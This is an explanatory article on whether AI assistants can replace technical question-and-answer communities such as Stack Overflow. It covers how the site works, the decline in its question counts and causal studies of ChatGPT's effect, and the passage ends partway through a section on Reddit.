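# Whether AI assistants can replace human question-and-answer communities for technical questions

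## How question-and-answer sites and AI assistants answer technical questions

A question-and-answer site is a website where anyone can post a question, volunteers answer it, and the exchange stays online for later readers. The largest one for programmers is Stack Overflow, which Jeff Atwood and Joel Spolsky launched in September 2008. By June 2025 its users had written more than 24 million questions and 36 million answers, many about programming languages such as JavaScript, Java and Python.

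Since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, programmers have had another place to ask questions. An AI assistant is a general-purpose system built on a language model, a program that generates text after training on a very large body of writing. It answers in private, in a chat window or inside the tools programmers use to write code. The number of new questions on Stack Overflow has fallen steeply since ChatGPT's release, and many people now ask whether assistants can replace such sites altogether. That depends on what the sites do, and following a single question through one site shows most of what they do.

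### One question on Stack Overflow

Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2024), in *An exploratory analysis of Community-based Question-Answering Platforms...*, picked out a real exchange in which a Stack Overflow user asked about the time complexity of a nested loop, that is, how fast the program's work grows as its input grows. Another user replied with an explanation and a code example. A simple loop of this kind, in the language Python, looks like this:

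```
for i in range(n):
    for j in range(i):
        total += 1
```

The work grows as n², as an asker might guess from the two loops. The asker might still hesitate, because the inner loop never runs the full n times. It runs zero times on the first pass of the outer loop, once on the second, and n − 1 times on the last, for a total of 0 + 1 + … + (n − 1) = n(n − 1)/2. For large n the squared term dominates, and time complexity ignores constant factors such as the half.

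To post the question, the asker registers, writes a title and a body, and attaches one to five tags, here perhaps "python" and "time-complexity". Tags sort the archive. *Characterization and Prediction of Questions without Accepted Answers on Stack Overflow* (2021) explains that they also put the question in front of people who may be able to answer it, because users subscribe to the tags they know something about.

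Other users may close the question to new answers before anyone has replied. Users with enough reputation (points earned by contributing to the site) can vote to close a question because an older one already covers it, a real risk for an elementary question about loops. They can also vote to close it because of how the asker put it. Stack Overflow's *the war of the closes* (2013) introduced the labels "too broad", "unclear what you're asking" and "primarily opinion based". If the asker edits a closed question, it goes to a queue where other users decide whether to reopen it. The site has recently loosened its rule against opinion-based questions. Since 19 February 2026, all users can ask open-ended questions that invite recommendations and personal experience (Stack Overflow, 2026), though the company still calls this an experiment.

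Closing questions improves the archive, because one good page on nested loops helps later readers more than fifty thin ones, but it can leave the person who asked without help. In the blog post *bye stack overflow* (2026), a member of more than 15 years describes leaving the site after other users closed and deleted a question that a software maintainer knew how to solve and wanted to answer. One of the users who closed it asked whether reopening the question would get the bug "more fixed". The member replied that a user was looking for help and a maintainer was willing to give it.

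If the loop question stays open, several people may answer it. One might work through the sum, another might state the result in a line, and a third might get it wrong. Readers vote each answer up or down, and its score is the number of up votes minus the number of down votes. Until recently a user needed 15 reputation points to vote up and 125 to vote down; Stack Overflow (2025) has since opened a limited form, "free votes", to people who have not yet earned those points. Voting takes one click, and nobody has to run the code or check the algebra first. A high score therefore means many readers found the answer useful, which is weaker evidence that it is correct than a test would be.

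Comments beneath a question or answer give details that a score cannot. A reader might ask whether `range(i)` includes i (it does not) or point out an arithmetic mistake. According to *RAG-Reflect* (2026), a paper on maintaining code using such comments, their uses include asking for clarification, correcting errors and warning about outdated functions. Users earn no reputation points for commenting. According to Stack Overflow's *A new look for comments* (2025), every registered user can now comment, whereas the site once required 50 reputation points.

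Users can also change the answer itself, and authors can freely edit their own posts. Shanto, Asaduzzaman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding Suggested Edits in Stack Overflow* that edits to another person's post take effect at once if the editor is above the threshold of 2,000 reputation points, while edits from users below it wait in a review queue. Two approvals generally apply the change and two rejections discard it, but a reviewer who finds the edit useful but incomplete can improve it first. An answer that several people have corrected may contain more than its first author knew.

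The asker can mark one answer as accepted to show that it solved their problem. *Quality-aware skill translation models for expert finding on StackOverflow* (2019) quotes a caution that many askers never return to accept an answer, and that those who do may not change their choice when a better one arrives later. Voters sometimes prefer a different answer from the one the asker accepted. Stack Overflow awards the Populist badge to the author of the top-scoring answer when it has more than double the score of an accepted answer that itself scored above 10. Stack Overflow reported that 21 people earned the badge in February 2026, some of them for replacing outdated solutions.

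Most people an answer helps never took part in the exchange. They find the page by typing an error message or a phrase such as "nested loop complexity" into a search engine, and they read it without registering. They can compare the competing answers and their scores, comments and dates, and see which answer was accepted. They may also copy the code. Stack Overflow (2025) introduced a copy button in November 2025 that adds three lines crediting the source.

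### Why volunteers answer without pay

Stack Overflow doesn't pay people who answer questions. It gives them reputation points instead, and the points system favours answers. *Gender Differences in Participation and Reward on Stack Overflow* (2018) lists 15 points for having an answer accepted, 2 for the asker who accepts it, and 2 for a successful suggested edit, up to a lifetime limit of 1,000 points from edits. Each upvote on an answer is worth 10. An accepted answer with twelve upvotes earns its author 135 points, and fifteen such answers are enough to pass the 2,000-point threshold for editing other people's posts directly. Upvotes keep arriving for as long as people read the page, so authors have a reason to write for future readers with the same problem.

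Reputation is therefore both a public score and a way of assigning responsibility. People who have written useful posts gain a say in editing and closing other people's posts. Users also elect moderators, who have more authority. *Productivity Gain, Community Strain* (Scholtz, Griva and colleagues, 2026) describes how these moderators enforce the rules while ordinary users vote, flag problems and edit. Badges reward the duller parts of this work. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2020) describes the Civic Duty badge, for casting 300 votes, and the Electorate badge, for voting on 600 questions.

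Points are only part of the reason people contribute. Hasan and colleagues cite earlier research in which contributors cared more about helping others, returning help they had received and making an impact than about money or pressure from an employer. Contributing can also help a person's career, because recruiters look at Stack Overflow profiles when they fill technical jobs. One drawback of the points system is that it rewards speed as well as care, because answering first is a quick way to collect votes. Hasan and colleagues also note that the pursuit of reputation can influence what people post.

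### The same question put to an AI assistant

Hasan and colleagues also typed the nested-loop question into ChatGPT and kept its first reply. No volunteer had to notice the question, and nobody could close it as a duplicate.

The reply came from a language model. Developers train such a model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in its training text by adjusting billions of numerical parameters. That text includes public posts, software documentation and program code; Hasan and colleagues name Stack Overflow and GitHub, the main public host of code, among the sources. Developers then train the model on examples of good replies and on people's ratings of replies, so that it answers questions instead of just continuing text. The training text contains many explanations of nested loops, and the model has learned what they have in common. It writes a new explanation, using the asker's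 own variable names if they are in the question, and can explain the same step again in simpler terms on request. The reply has no human author and no score, and it usually doesn't match any single post that the asker could look up.

A model stops learning this way at its training cutoff, the date its training data ends. Hasan and colleagues used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 for their main comparison, which had training data up to June 2021. They tested it on questions from 2022 so that it was unlikely to have already seen the answers. The cutoff hardly matters for questions about loops, because the arithmetic does not change, but it matters a great deal for questions about a library whose commands changed last month.

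An assistant can get around the cutoff by looking things up. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant passages to the model's input before the model writes its answer. The collection may be the open web, a product's documentation or a question-and-answer site. In November 2025 Stack Overflow launched a server that lets AI assistants and coding agents draw on the site's posts directly, limited to 100 requests a day during its trial phase. The site's own assistant, AI Assist, also uses retrieval and links to its sources on cards beneath each reply. Readers have to follow those links to see the votes and comments.

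A coding agent is an AI assistant that can also read a project's files, run code and test its own answer. Given the loop above, it can run the program with n = 1,000 and n = 2,000 and print the final value of `total` each time. The results are 499,500 and 1,999,000, so doubling n multiplies the work by almost exactly four, as expected for growth in n². A chatbot answering without running code, or a voter skimming the page, has not checked the explanation in this way.

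Two runs do not prove a formula for every n, so the algebra is the better argument here. Running code is more useful when the question is why a particular program fails. The agent can reproduce the error, change a line and run the program again in the asker's own project, with the same library versions. A volunteer on a website sees only what the asker chose to post. Still, a test covers only the cases that someone thought to include. When the agent writes both the repair and the test, one misunderstanding of what the program should do can make both wrong.

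A conversation with an AI assistant usually leaves no public record, so search engines cannot find it and the next person with the same problem starts afresh. In *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?*, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2023) stress that OpenAI owns conversations with ChatGPT and that only the company can learn from them. A user can, however, publish a conversation, and a fix may end up in a public code repository, usually without the question that led to it. Stack Overflow for Agents, which opened for public testing in June 2026, is a more deliberate exception. Tech Times' *Stack Overflow for Agents Enters Beta* (2026) describes it as a shared collection of knowledge that coding agents can search and add to, with checks by several agents and a link to human users' reputation to keep out false fixes.

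### Three jobs that an assistant might replace

A Stack Overflow page serves three purposes at once. An AI assistant could take over any one of them without the others, and the following sections examine each one.

The first job is answering the person who asks, and both speed and courtesy matter. The asker of the loop question wants to know whether the work grows as n², preferably in the next few minutes, and doesn't need anyone else to see the answer. A site does this job when someone willing and able to answer sees the question before the asker gives up. An assistant does it when the reply is correct, fits the asker's situation, and is clear enough to use.

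On a question-and-answer site, people who notice a mistake in someone else's answer can point it out where later readers will see it. In a private conversation with an AI assistant, the asker is often the only person checking the answer, and someone who could reliably spot a wrong answer would have had less need to ask. A coding agent can partly make up for this by running tests, especially when a program either works or fails. Tests help less with questions such as which of two database designs will be easier to maintain in five years, where the useful check is someone else's experience. Public checking depends on competent people reviewing the page, and readers can't easily tell whether anyone has done so recently.

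The third job is adding to public knowledge. Economists call something a public good when one person's use leaves no less for others and it is hard to exclude anyone. A solved question on an open website comes close to that, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues treat the stock of such questions as a digital public good. Its users include learners, professionals and AI developers, who train models on it. A fortieth explanation of nested loops adds almost nothing to that stock, but the first public account of a fault and its fix in last week's release of a popular library can save thousands of people from working it out themselves. If an assistant finds the same fix in a private session, the next programmer's assistant may have to find it again.

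## Counts of questions and visits

Stack Overflow belongs to Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites that one company runs. Anyone can search the sites' posts through the Data Explorer, a public database tool, and most published figures on Stack Overflow's decline come from there. The query that people share most often counts the questions posted each month, as PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, explains.

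*Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives the results as of 24 October 2026. The last column below divides each total by the number of days, so that the unfinished month of October can be compared with the other months.

| Month | New questions | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 | 6,683 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT's release) | 109,120 | 3,637 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 | 578 |
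| December 2025 | 4,166 | 134 |
| June 2026 | 1,705 | 57 |
| July 2026 | 1,175 | 38 |
| August 2026 | 1,019 | 33 |
| September 2026 | 969 | 32 |
| 1–24 October 2026 | 808 | 34 |

The monthly total fell by 47% between March 2014 and November 2022, and by 99% between November 2022 and September 2026. That is a fall of about 7% a year before ChatGPT and about 71% a year since. The site now receives far fewer questions a month than it did during its closed beta. Testers posted 3,744 questions in August 2008, according to *I Forgot About the Website I Used to Live On*, an essay by a former contributor.

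The number of questions asked each month has fallen by about 108,000 since ChatGPT's release, and 91,000 of that drop had happened by December 2024. The percentage decline has sped up, though, with the monthly total falling 77% in the year to December 2025 and another 77% in the next nine months. Bennett, a user with more than 130,000 reputation points, found that the year-on-year decline steepened every month from September 2025, going from 75.6% to 85.9%. The monthly total has stayed close to 1,000 since August 2026, but three months are too few to conclude that it has stopped falling.

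### Why one month has several totals

Published counts of Stack Overflow questions for December 2025 range from 3,314 to 6,866. Techzine's *Stack Overflow in freefall* gave 3,862, PPC Land gave 3,314 in August 2026, and Cornelißen gave 4,166 in October. Oh's *Stack Overflow’s forum is dead thanks to AI* gave the highest count because its chart includes deleted questions, which the usual query leaves out. jpluimers (2026), a programmer who blogged about the article, noticed this and found a query that also includes them.

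If the counts of 6,866 and 3,862 date from about the same time, users and moderators had removed about 44% of December's questions within weeks. The higher count is closer to the number of times somebody came to the site for help, while the lower one is closer to the number of questions the month added to the public archive.

A month's total usually shrinks after the month ends because people keep deleting posts. In the first days of August 2026, PPC Land found 1,442 questions for July. A week later, Huxiu's *Stack Overflow月度新提问量降至1304个，AI工具与社区文化导致衰退* (2026) reported 1,304, and by late October 1,175 were left. Much of the shrinking seems to happen early. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026) cites an early count of 25,566 for December 2024. About 30% of those questions were gone by August 2026, but only 23 more disappeared over the next eleven weeks.

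| Month | Earlier count | PPC Land, August 2026 | Cornelißen, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | – | 207,204 | 207,169 |
| November 2022 | 108,563 | – | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 25,566 | 17,938 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 3,862 | 3,314 | 4,166 |
| June 2026 | – | 1,076 | 1,705 |
| July 2026 | – | 1,442 | 1,175 |

Deleting posts can only lower a total, so it cannot explain why the totals for December 2025 and June 2026 rose between August and October. The August copy of the database may have been incomplete, or somebody may have restored a batch of posts; neither source gives a reason. PPC Land noted that July 2026 was 34% above June and raised the possibility that the decline was levelling off, but allowed that the rise might be an artefact of the data. In the October copy, July is 31% *below* June. At around a thousand questions a month, a change from one month to the next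 may reflect changes in the database more than changes in what programmers do.

The long-run decline holds despite all of this. Techzine's figures show a fall of 78% in the year to December 2025, PPC Land's show 81.5% and Cornelißen's show 77%. PPC Land also argues that the true fall since 2014 is steeper than the counts suggest, because users and moderators have had twelve years to delete posts from the peak month and only weeks to delete recent ones. Using old percentages causes larger errors. In July 2026, The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) put the fall since ChatGPT's release at nearly 76%, which matches the early count for December 2024. By June 2026 the fall was about 98%.

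A more dramatic mistake came on 5 January 2026, when Slashdot's *Stack Overflow Went From 200,000 Monthly Questions To Nearly Zero* (2026) reported that monthly questions had fallen to about 300. Many people repeated the number. The popular query includes the current month, so the last point on its chart almost certainly covered only the first few days of January. ITPro's *If it would go away tomorrow, I wouldn't even notice it* (2026) gives 2,640 questions for the whole month, and PPC Land's later count is 2,910, or 94 a day. Three days at that rate make about 280. In the same week, another PPC Land article (2026) put the total at under 50,000 by late 2025, which was true, but the actual total was less than an eighth of that. August's chart also included an incomplete month, and its last point was 40.

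### Visits

Most readers never post, so a count of questions misses most use of the site. Visits are harder to count because outsiders depend on what the company chooses to publish.

In the summer of 2023, a graph shared on social media was read as showing that Stack Overflow had lost 35% or 50% of its traffic. Stack Overflow (2023) replied in August that traffic that year was about 5% below 2022 on average. The drop in April was larger, about 14%, which the company thought was probably because developers were trying GPT-4, released by OpenAI in March. It attributed the much larger drop in the graph to two changes in measurement. In May 2022 the company had reclassified the cookie that Google Analytics uses to recognise visitors, and the tool began to record fewer visitors. In September 2022 it moved to a new version of the tool but left the old statistics on a page that only users with more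 than 25,000 reputation points could see. Comparing traffic across those dates therefore overstates the loss, because the software had stopped counting some readers.

The company had an obvious interest in reporting a small number, but its account of the error is specific, and both changes came before ChatGPT. One reply under the note gives some reason for doubt. A user since 2011, who rarely answered questions, had for years earned about 75 reputation points a month from votes on old posts. In 2023 the monthly total fell to about half that. Votes on old posts roughly indicate how many people still read them, though one user's points are a very small sample, and readers may have been voting less often.

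If the 5% figure is roughly right, visits fell much less than new questions in 2023. New questions fell by 41% that year, from 1,336,266 to 788,512 by PPC Land's count. People can still find help by searching the archive even when hardly anyone adds to it, at least until its answers go out of date.

Later evidence on visits is weaker. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of developers, 82% of respondents visited the site at least a few times a month and 25% visited at least daily, according to PPC Land's January article. Because the site ran the survey itself, people who still use it were probably more likely to take part. *AI Didn't Start the Fire* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2025) puts visitors to the whole network of 173 sites at over 100 million a month, but cites that figure from another source. In October 2026, according to Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), the company's senior vice-president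 of community argued that people who predict its end mistake a change in how people reach knowledge for the loss of that knowledge. The argument has some merit, because when an AI assistant fetches and summarises a Stack Overflow page, a programmer may use the answer without visiting the site. Visits could then fall faster than use of the archive, and no published figure separates the two.

### Answers, contributors and other sites

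The number of answers per question fell before ChatGPT arrived. jpluimers counted questions and answers, including deleted ones, and found more than one answer per question until roughly 2018 and fewer than one from 2020 on. Answers therefore fell by a larger proportion than questions over that period. An average below one means that some questions got no answer, and many probably did not get one, since popular questions get several.

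Voting declined too. Another user, who had 64,000 reputation points, replied to the company's traffic note after finding in the site's own statistics that questions and answers had each dropped by more than 70% since May 2020, and upvotes and acceptances by 60 to 80%. May 2020 was a pandemic peak, so starting there exaggerates the decline, but the user found the drop only about ten percentage points smaller when measured from June 2019. Fewer votes mean that fewer readers are sorting good answers from bad, so public checking, the second of the site's three jobs, was shrinking along with the first.

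Contributors are harder to count than posts, because most people who post rarely return. PPC Land's January article cites a 2013 study in which 75% of users asked only one question, 65% answered only one, and 8% answered more than five. The site has always depended on a small core of users, and a monthly total can stay steady for some time while that core shrinks, or collapse while the core remains. SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026) describes an example of such a collapse, from a study of seven Stack Exchange sites by Du and colleagues. On the sites where AI answers best, the share of newcomers still active after a year fell by nearly half after ChatGPT's release, while the number of committed regulars barely changed.

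The widely quoted monthly totals cover only Stack Overflow. Subjects such as mathematics have their own sites in the network, with their own volunteers and rules, so Stack Overflow's 99% figure does not necessarily apply to them.

### The decline before ChatGPT

March 2014 was the busiest month, but PPC Land's yearly totals stayed above two million from 2013 through 2017 and peaked at 2,183,926 in 2016. *I Forgot About the Website I Used to Live On* dates the sustained decline to March 2018, when questions were 14.2% below the year before. The pandemic brought a brief recovery to 1,855,259 in 2020, but by 2022 the total had fallen to 1,336,266, 39% below 2016. In 2023 alone, it fell by a slightly larger percentage than it had over those six years.

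The best-known explanation is that the site drove newcomers away. Slashdot's January article and the former contributor's essay both say that moderation became more efficient in 2014 and that users began to close more questions. PPC Land cites a 2023 study of 968 posts by new users, which found that 49% were closed, received no reply, or were voted down without explanation. Huxiu reports that users closed or marked down nearly half of new users' questions. If this is the same statistic, Huxiu's description omits the questions that received no reply, which may reflect a shortage of volunteers more than hostility. The company accepted part of the criticism in April 2018, when Jay Hanlon, then its vice-president of culture and experience, wrote that too many people found the site hostile or elitist.

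Stricter closing would lower the monthly totals in two ways. Some people would stop asking, and users would delete more of the questions that others still asked, which the usual query doesn't count. But if closing changed in 2014, the timing fits poorly, because yearly totals held up for three more years. Defenders of the explanation can reply that the damage was bound to be slow, because beginners who left in 2014 would not be there as experienced contributors in 2018. This is plausible, but it cannot be confirmed from the totals.

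Saturation is a less bitter explanation. According to jpluimers, people had already asked most of the fundamental questions on each topic, and few new programming languages had become popular in the past decade to prompt new ones. Futurism's *Stack Underflow* quotes a user who rarely needed to post because a problem was easy enough to solve alone, common enough for someone to have asked before, or so obscure that asking was pointless. On this view, the fall in questions is partly a sign of success, since a programmer who finds a good page from 2013 has no reason to write a new one. Saturation would also explain why visits held up better than questions in 2023. Its effect is hard to separate from that of closing questions, because users close duplicates.

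Programmers also had other places to go. jpluimers thinks GitHub discussions took over a lot of the traffic, and a question about a library can reach its maintainers there. A commenter under Slashdot's January article also suggests Reddit, Slack and Discord when a search engine fails. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, according to PPC Land, 60.5% of respondents used YouTube as a developer community, as did 70% of those learning to code, but the survey did not measure how many had turned to video before ChatGPT. Search engines can usually find a GitHub discussion but not an answer in a chat group. If many programmers had moved to chat groups by 2022, some technical knowledge was already becoming hard for the public to find.

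Relations between the company and its volunteers were also worsening. Wu and colleagues read 2,070 messages on the network's policy forum and interviewed 14 current and former users, moderators and employees to find out why contributors and moderators went on strike in June 2023. They trace the conflict back to at least 2019. In their account, the company stopped making decisions with its volunteers and began announcing decisions to them, and the arrival of AI-written posts then made an old grievance urgent. The paper's title, *AI Didn't Start the Fire*, refers to the strike, though people sometimes cite it as if it explained why questions fell. The study has good evidence on why committed volunteers lost faith in the company, but beginners asking for help with code had probably never heard of the dispute.

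All four explanations probably hold some truth for the years before 2022, but none of them predicts the much steeper fall that followed. The archive was not much more complete in December 2022 than in October, and users had been complaining about rude moderators for years. Between 2020 and 2022, yearly questions fell by about 15% a year, a rate that was steep partly because the pandemic had inflated the 2020 total. By a rough calculation, if monthly questions had kept falling at that rate from November 2022, the site would have received about 58,000 in September 2026 instead of the 969 it did receive.

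### What a count leaves out

Even so, the missing 57,000 do not measure AI's effect. In *Questions Humans Still Ask*, Poleg notes that the 2023 strike and changes in policy on AI-written content also happened in this period, and concludes that nobody can attribute the whole decline after 2022 to AI. A decline can also cause further decline, because questions wait longer for answers when fewer volunteers are watching, which makes people less likely to ask. Not every community shrank. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) found steady posting in 26 advice communities on Reddit, a large discussion site.

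A question that is never posted has no recorded outcome either. The programmer may have got a correct answer from an assistant in ten seconds, or a wrong one that took a day to discover. Others will have found an old page, asked a colleague or given up. Each case lowers the monthly total by one, but an assistant correctly answered the programmer's question in only some of them.

The totals also count every question equally, whether it repeats an old one or reports a new fault. TylerH (2026), a user who has spent more than a decade tidying the archive, guesses that 600,000 of the site's roughly 24 million questions are worth keeping at best, and suggests that perhaps 10,000 new ones a month would suit the number of volunteers left. By that standard, the site was getting far too many questions in 2014, and most of the fall since then was welcome, but September's total was only a tenth of the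 suggested monthly figure. How much public knowledge was lost depends on which questions people stopped asking. Site-wide totals don't show this, and, as *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (2026) points out, they don't show which users stopped taking part either.

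## Natural experiments on what AI caused

Working out how much of the fall ChatGPT caused requires an estimate of how many questions programmers would have posted without it. Comparing counts from before and after the release doesn't provide that estimate. Da Silva, Samhi and Khomh (2024), in *ChatGPT vs LLaMA*, counted 674,425 new questions on Stack Overflow in the five months before the release and 578,115 in the five months after, a drop of 14%. But questions were already falling by about 15% a year, enough to account for a drop of 6 or 7% over five months without AI. The two periods also cover different seasons, and the second includes Christmas.

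Researchers can get around the problem with natural experiments, in which an event outside their control affects one group and has little or no effect on a similar group. The second group then suggests what would have happened to the first without the event.

### Difference-in-differences

Most of these studies use a method called difference-in-differences, which takes the change in the affected group and subtracts the change in the comparison group. Suppose an AI assistant appears that helps programmers but not gardeners, and two invented sites record these weekly totals:

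| | Questions before | Questions after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming site | 1,000 | 700 | −30% |
| Gardening site | 200 | 180 | −10% |

The gardening site lost 10% for reasons that had nothing to do with the assistant, perhaps a public holiday. If the programming site would also have lost 10% without the assistant, it would have received 900 questions. It received 700, so the estimated effect of the assistant is a 22% fall from 900. Researchers usually work with logarithms, which turn the division of 700 by 900 into a subtraction.

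The estimate depends on assuming that both sites would have followed the same trend without the assistant. Nobody can test that directly, because the assistant did appear, but earlier data can cast doubt on it. The test is to repeat the calculation using a placebo date, which is a date before the assistant existed that is treated as its release date. Suppose that in the previous year the programming site had gone from 1,250 questions to 1,000 while the gardening site stayed at 200. The calculation would then give a fall of 20% that the assistant could not have caused. That would suggest that the programming site had been shrinking faster for years and that the assistant changed very little.

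The estimate would instead be too small if gardeners had also started using the assistant, because the 10% drop being subtracted would then include some of the assistant's effect.

### Stack Overflow and four less exposed forums

The best-known study, *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024), compares Stack Overflow with four similar forums whose users had less to gain from ChatGPT. Two are programming sites, the Russian-language version of Stack Overflow and the Chinese site Segmentfault. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Russia or China, though people there could reach it with software that hides a user's location. The other two are Mathematics, a Stack Exchange site for university-level questions, and MathOverflow, which is for research-level questions. At the time, the free version of ChatGPT scored in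 the bottom fifth on advanced high-school mathematics exams, so it was a poor substitute for either site.

The researchers counted the questions and answers posted each week from January 2022 to May 2023. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, weekly posts on Stack Overflow fell from about 60,000 to 40,000, a drop that would have taken nearly three years at the earlier pace. Relative to the four forums, posts were 15% lower on average over the 25 weeks after the release. The gap widened as more people started using ChatGPT and levelled off at about 25% by the end of April 2023.

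The 25% fall that people usually quote is for questions and answers together at the end of the period, although it is often described as a fall in questions. Questions alone fell by 10% on average, with a 95% confidence interval that just includes zero. Answers therefore fell further than questions in those first months. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues suggest that answering had become less rewarding because fewer programmers were there to notice a good answer.

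They call the 25% a lower bound because ChatGPT must have drawn some users away from the comparison forums too. That reasoning is sound, but anything else that hurt only Stack Overflow that winter would make the estimate too high. One possible cause is Stack Overflow's ban on answers written with ChatGPT. The ban came within a week of ChatGPT's release, so a study of the release cannot easily separate the effects of the two. Wang and Zheng (2024) studied such bans in *Can Banning AI-generated Content Save User-Generated Q&A Platforms?*. According to the summary in *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (2026), they found that both questions and answers fell afterwards, and that the loss of answers partly drove the loss of questions. Some of the effect that researchers attribute to ChatGPT may therefore come from the ban.

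A long-standing decline peculiar to Stack Overflow is a less likely source of error. The five sites had moved in a similar way for most of 2022. The result also held when del Rio-Chanona and colleagues started the data in 2019, dropped the Russian and Chinese sites, or allowed each site its own steady trend. They included those trends in the main calculation of their 2023 preprint and estimated an average fall of 15.6%. A decline that sped up in December 2022 for some other reason would still distort their estimate.

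The team also asked whether programmers were taking only their poor questions to ChatGPT. If so, the remaining posts should have attracted better votes. But scores five weeks after posting hardly changed. The share of posts with negative scores stayed flat, and the share of well-received questions rose slightly and briefly. On this measure, the site lost good posts along with bad ones. Votes are only a rough measure of quality, though, and several studies, including *Stack Overflow Is Not Dead Yet* (2025), found that questions became longer and harder.

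Stack Overflow's 2023 survey of developers weakly supports the finding. Respondents who used ChatGPT were 0.8 percentage points less likely to contribute to the site every week than non-users of similar age, experience and occupation. The difference is small, and this survey, too, probably over-represents people who still use the site.

### Comparing programming languages

Comparing subjects within Stack Overflow avoids some of the problems of comparing websites, because a ban or a quarrel with moderators affects every subject on the site. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated how much the trend in weekly posts changed after ChatGPT's release for each of 69 tags covering programming languages and related tools. Most trends turned downwards, with Python and JavaScript among the most affected. The fall tended to be larger for languages that more GitHub projects used (a correlation of −0.45),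 as one would expect if ChatGPT answered best where it had seen the most code. Programmers' pay in each language made no clear difference. Posts about CUDA, Nvidia's system for running computations on graphics cards, may have risen slightly, probably because more people were working on AI.

*The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (Burtch, Lee and Chen, 2024) found a similar pattern among the 50 most popular tags. Python, CSS, SQL and the data library pandas lost many questions. Amazon Web Services, Docker and Microsoft Azure lost relatively few, and questions about these often depend on how a particular company has set up its systems. *Engagement or entanglement?* (Sanatizadeh, Lu and colleagues) studied a large question-and-answer community and found that the loss of posts and users was concentrated in technology.

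These comparisons are good evidence that AI caused part of the fall. Rude moderation could explain the same pattern only if moderators had started in December 2022 to drive away Python programmers faster than users of rare languages. Saturation explains the pattern somewhat better, since popular languages have the fullest archives, but it cannot explain why the fall was so sudden.

A comparison between languages cannot measure the total effect, because it subtracts whatever loss they all shared, and most of the less popular languages lost questions too. It also cannot isolate the role of training data, because widely used languages also attract the most beginners, who may have had other reasons to prefer a chatbot.

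The 69 estimates are also hard to compare across tags because they are in standard deviations, which measure a fall against the normal variation in each tag's weekly count. Small tags vary more by chance, relative to their size. A 20% fall is two standard deviations for a tag that normally varies by 10%, but only one for a tag that varies by 20%, so the same percentage loss looks smaller on the smaller tag. This could explain some of the link with popularity, although a separate difference-in-differences comparison of more and less popular languages gave the same result.

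### Visits, and the contrast with Reddit

Burtch and colleagues also estimated the effect on visits. They used daily traffic to the 1,000 most popular websites to build a weighted mixture of other sites that had closely tracked Stack Overflow's traffic before ChatGPT's release, a technique called synthetic control. After the release, Stack Overflow's traffic fell about 12% below the mixture's, or roughly a million people a day. The company's figure for 2023, a 5% drop, is smaller, but it compares traffic with the year before rather than with what traffic would have been without ChatGPT.

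They compared the number of questions asked in the winter of 2022–23 with the number asked the winter before. This removes the usual seasonal change and any steady decline, since both would appear in each winter, but it doesn't remove a decline that was already accelerating. They found a marked fall, which del Rio-Chanona and colleagues put at roughly 20% within 15 weeks.

Burtch and colleagues then repeated the analysis on Reddit communities devoted to the same subjects and found no fall. They attribute the difference to social ties. Stack Overflow exists to exchange information, whereas Reddit's developer communities are more sociable, and ChatGPT is a better substitute for information than for company. If they are right, a site could protect itself by giving members more room to talk to one another.

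The explanation is plausible, but the study did not measure how well users knew each other. The explanation is based on a comparison of two websites that differ in many other ways. Reddit's rules are looser, so people can post questions there that Stack Overflow might close. Reddit's totals also count posts of every kind, including news and opinions, so requests for help could fall without changing the total much. The study also had no Reddit data for JavaScript or Django, two subjects that lost many questions on Stack Overflow.

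### Fewer questions, but more answers from AI users

The estimate closest to the 2024 result comes from Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can ChatGPT Kill User-Generated Q&A Platforms?*. Using several research designs, they found that ChatGPT reduced questions on Stack Overflow by 14.09% on average, and by 27.88% by May 2023. They also found that the site kept fewer of its users and attracted fewer new ones.

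This study's estimates changed between versions, which is a reason for caution about exact figures. *ChatGPT Is A User-Generated Knowledge-Sharing Killer* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version, put the fall at only 2.6%, according to a later literature review. The final estimate, by the same team for the same site and event, is five times as large. The earlier version also found no significant change in question scores, while the final one reports a substantial rise in average question quality. Both versions show a fall, and the later figure agrees better with what others found.

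Shan and Qiu (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Generative AI on Users’ Voluntary Knowledge Contribution*, compared contributors who used ChatGPT with those who did not. The AI users wrote more answers, and their answers were shorter and easier to read. Alsup (2025), in *Using AI tools empowers and burdens users in online Q&A communities*, an article from Qiu's university, reports that they wrote almost 17% more answers a day and that their answers were about 23% shorter. The increase in answers was smaller among the heaviest users, which Shan and Qiu attribute to the mental effort of reading and correcting the tool's output.

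This is consistent with the fall in posts across the site. Da Silva and colleagues counted 22% fewer answers in the five months after the release than in the five months before, but some volunteers can write more while the total falls if enough others stop. It is also unclear whether the tool made anyone more productive, because contributors chose whether to use it, and those who tried it may already have been about to become more active. None of the three measures (number, length and readability) assesses whether the answers were correct.

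### Reddit communities and 66 placebo dates

*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, published in September 2026 by Hazem Ibrahim and Yasir Zaki of New York University Abu Dhabi, is the most serious challenge to these estimates. Ibrahim and Zaki tracked monthly posts in 26 Reddit communities where people ask for facts or instructions on subjects such as tax, law, car repair and computers. The comparison group was 90 hobby communities, such as those for knitting and houseplants, where members mostly post projects and photographs. They compared posts from December 2021 through May 2022 with posts from the same six months a year later.

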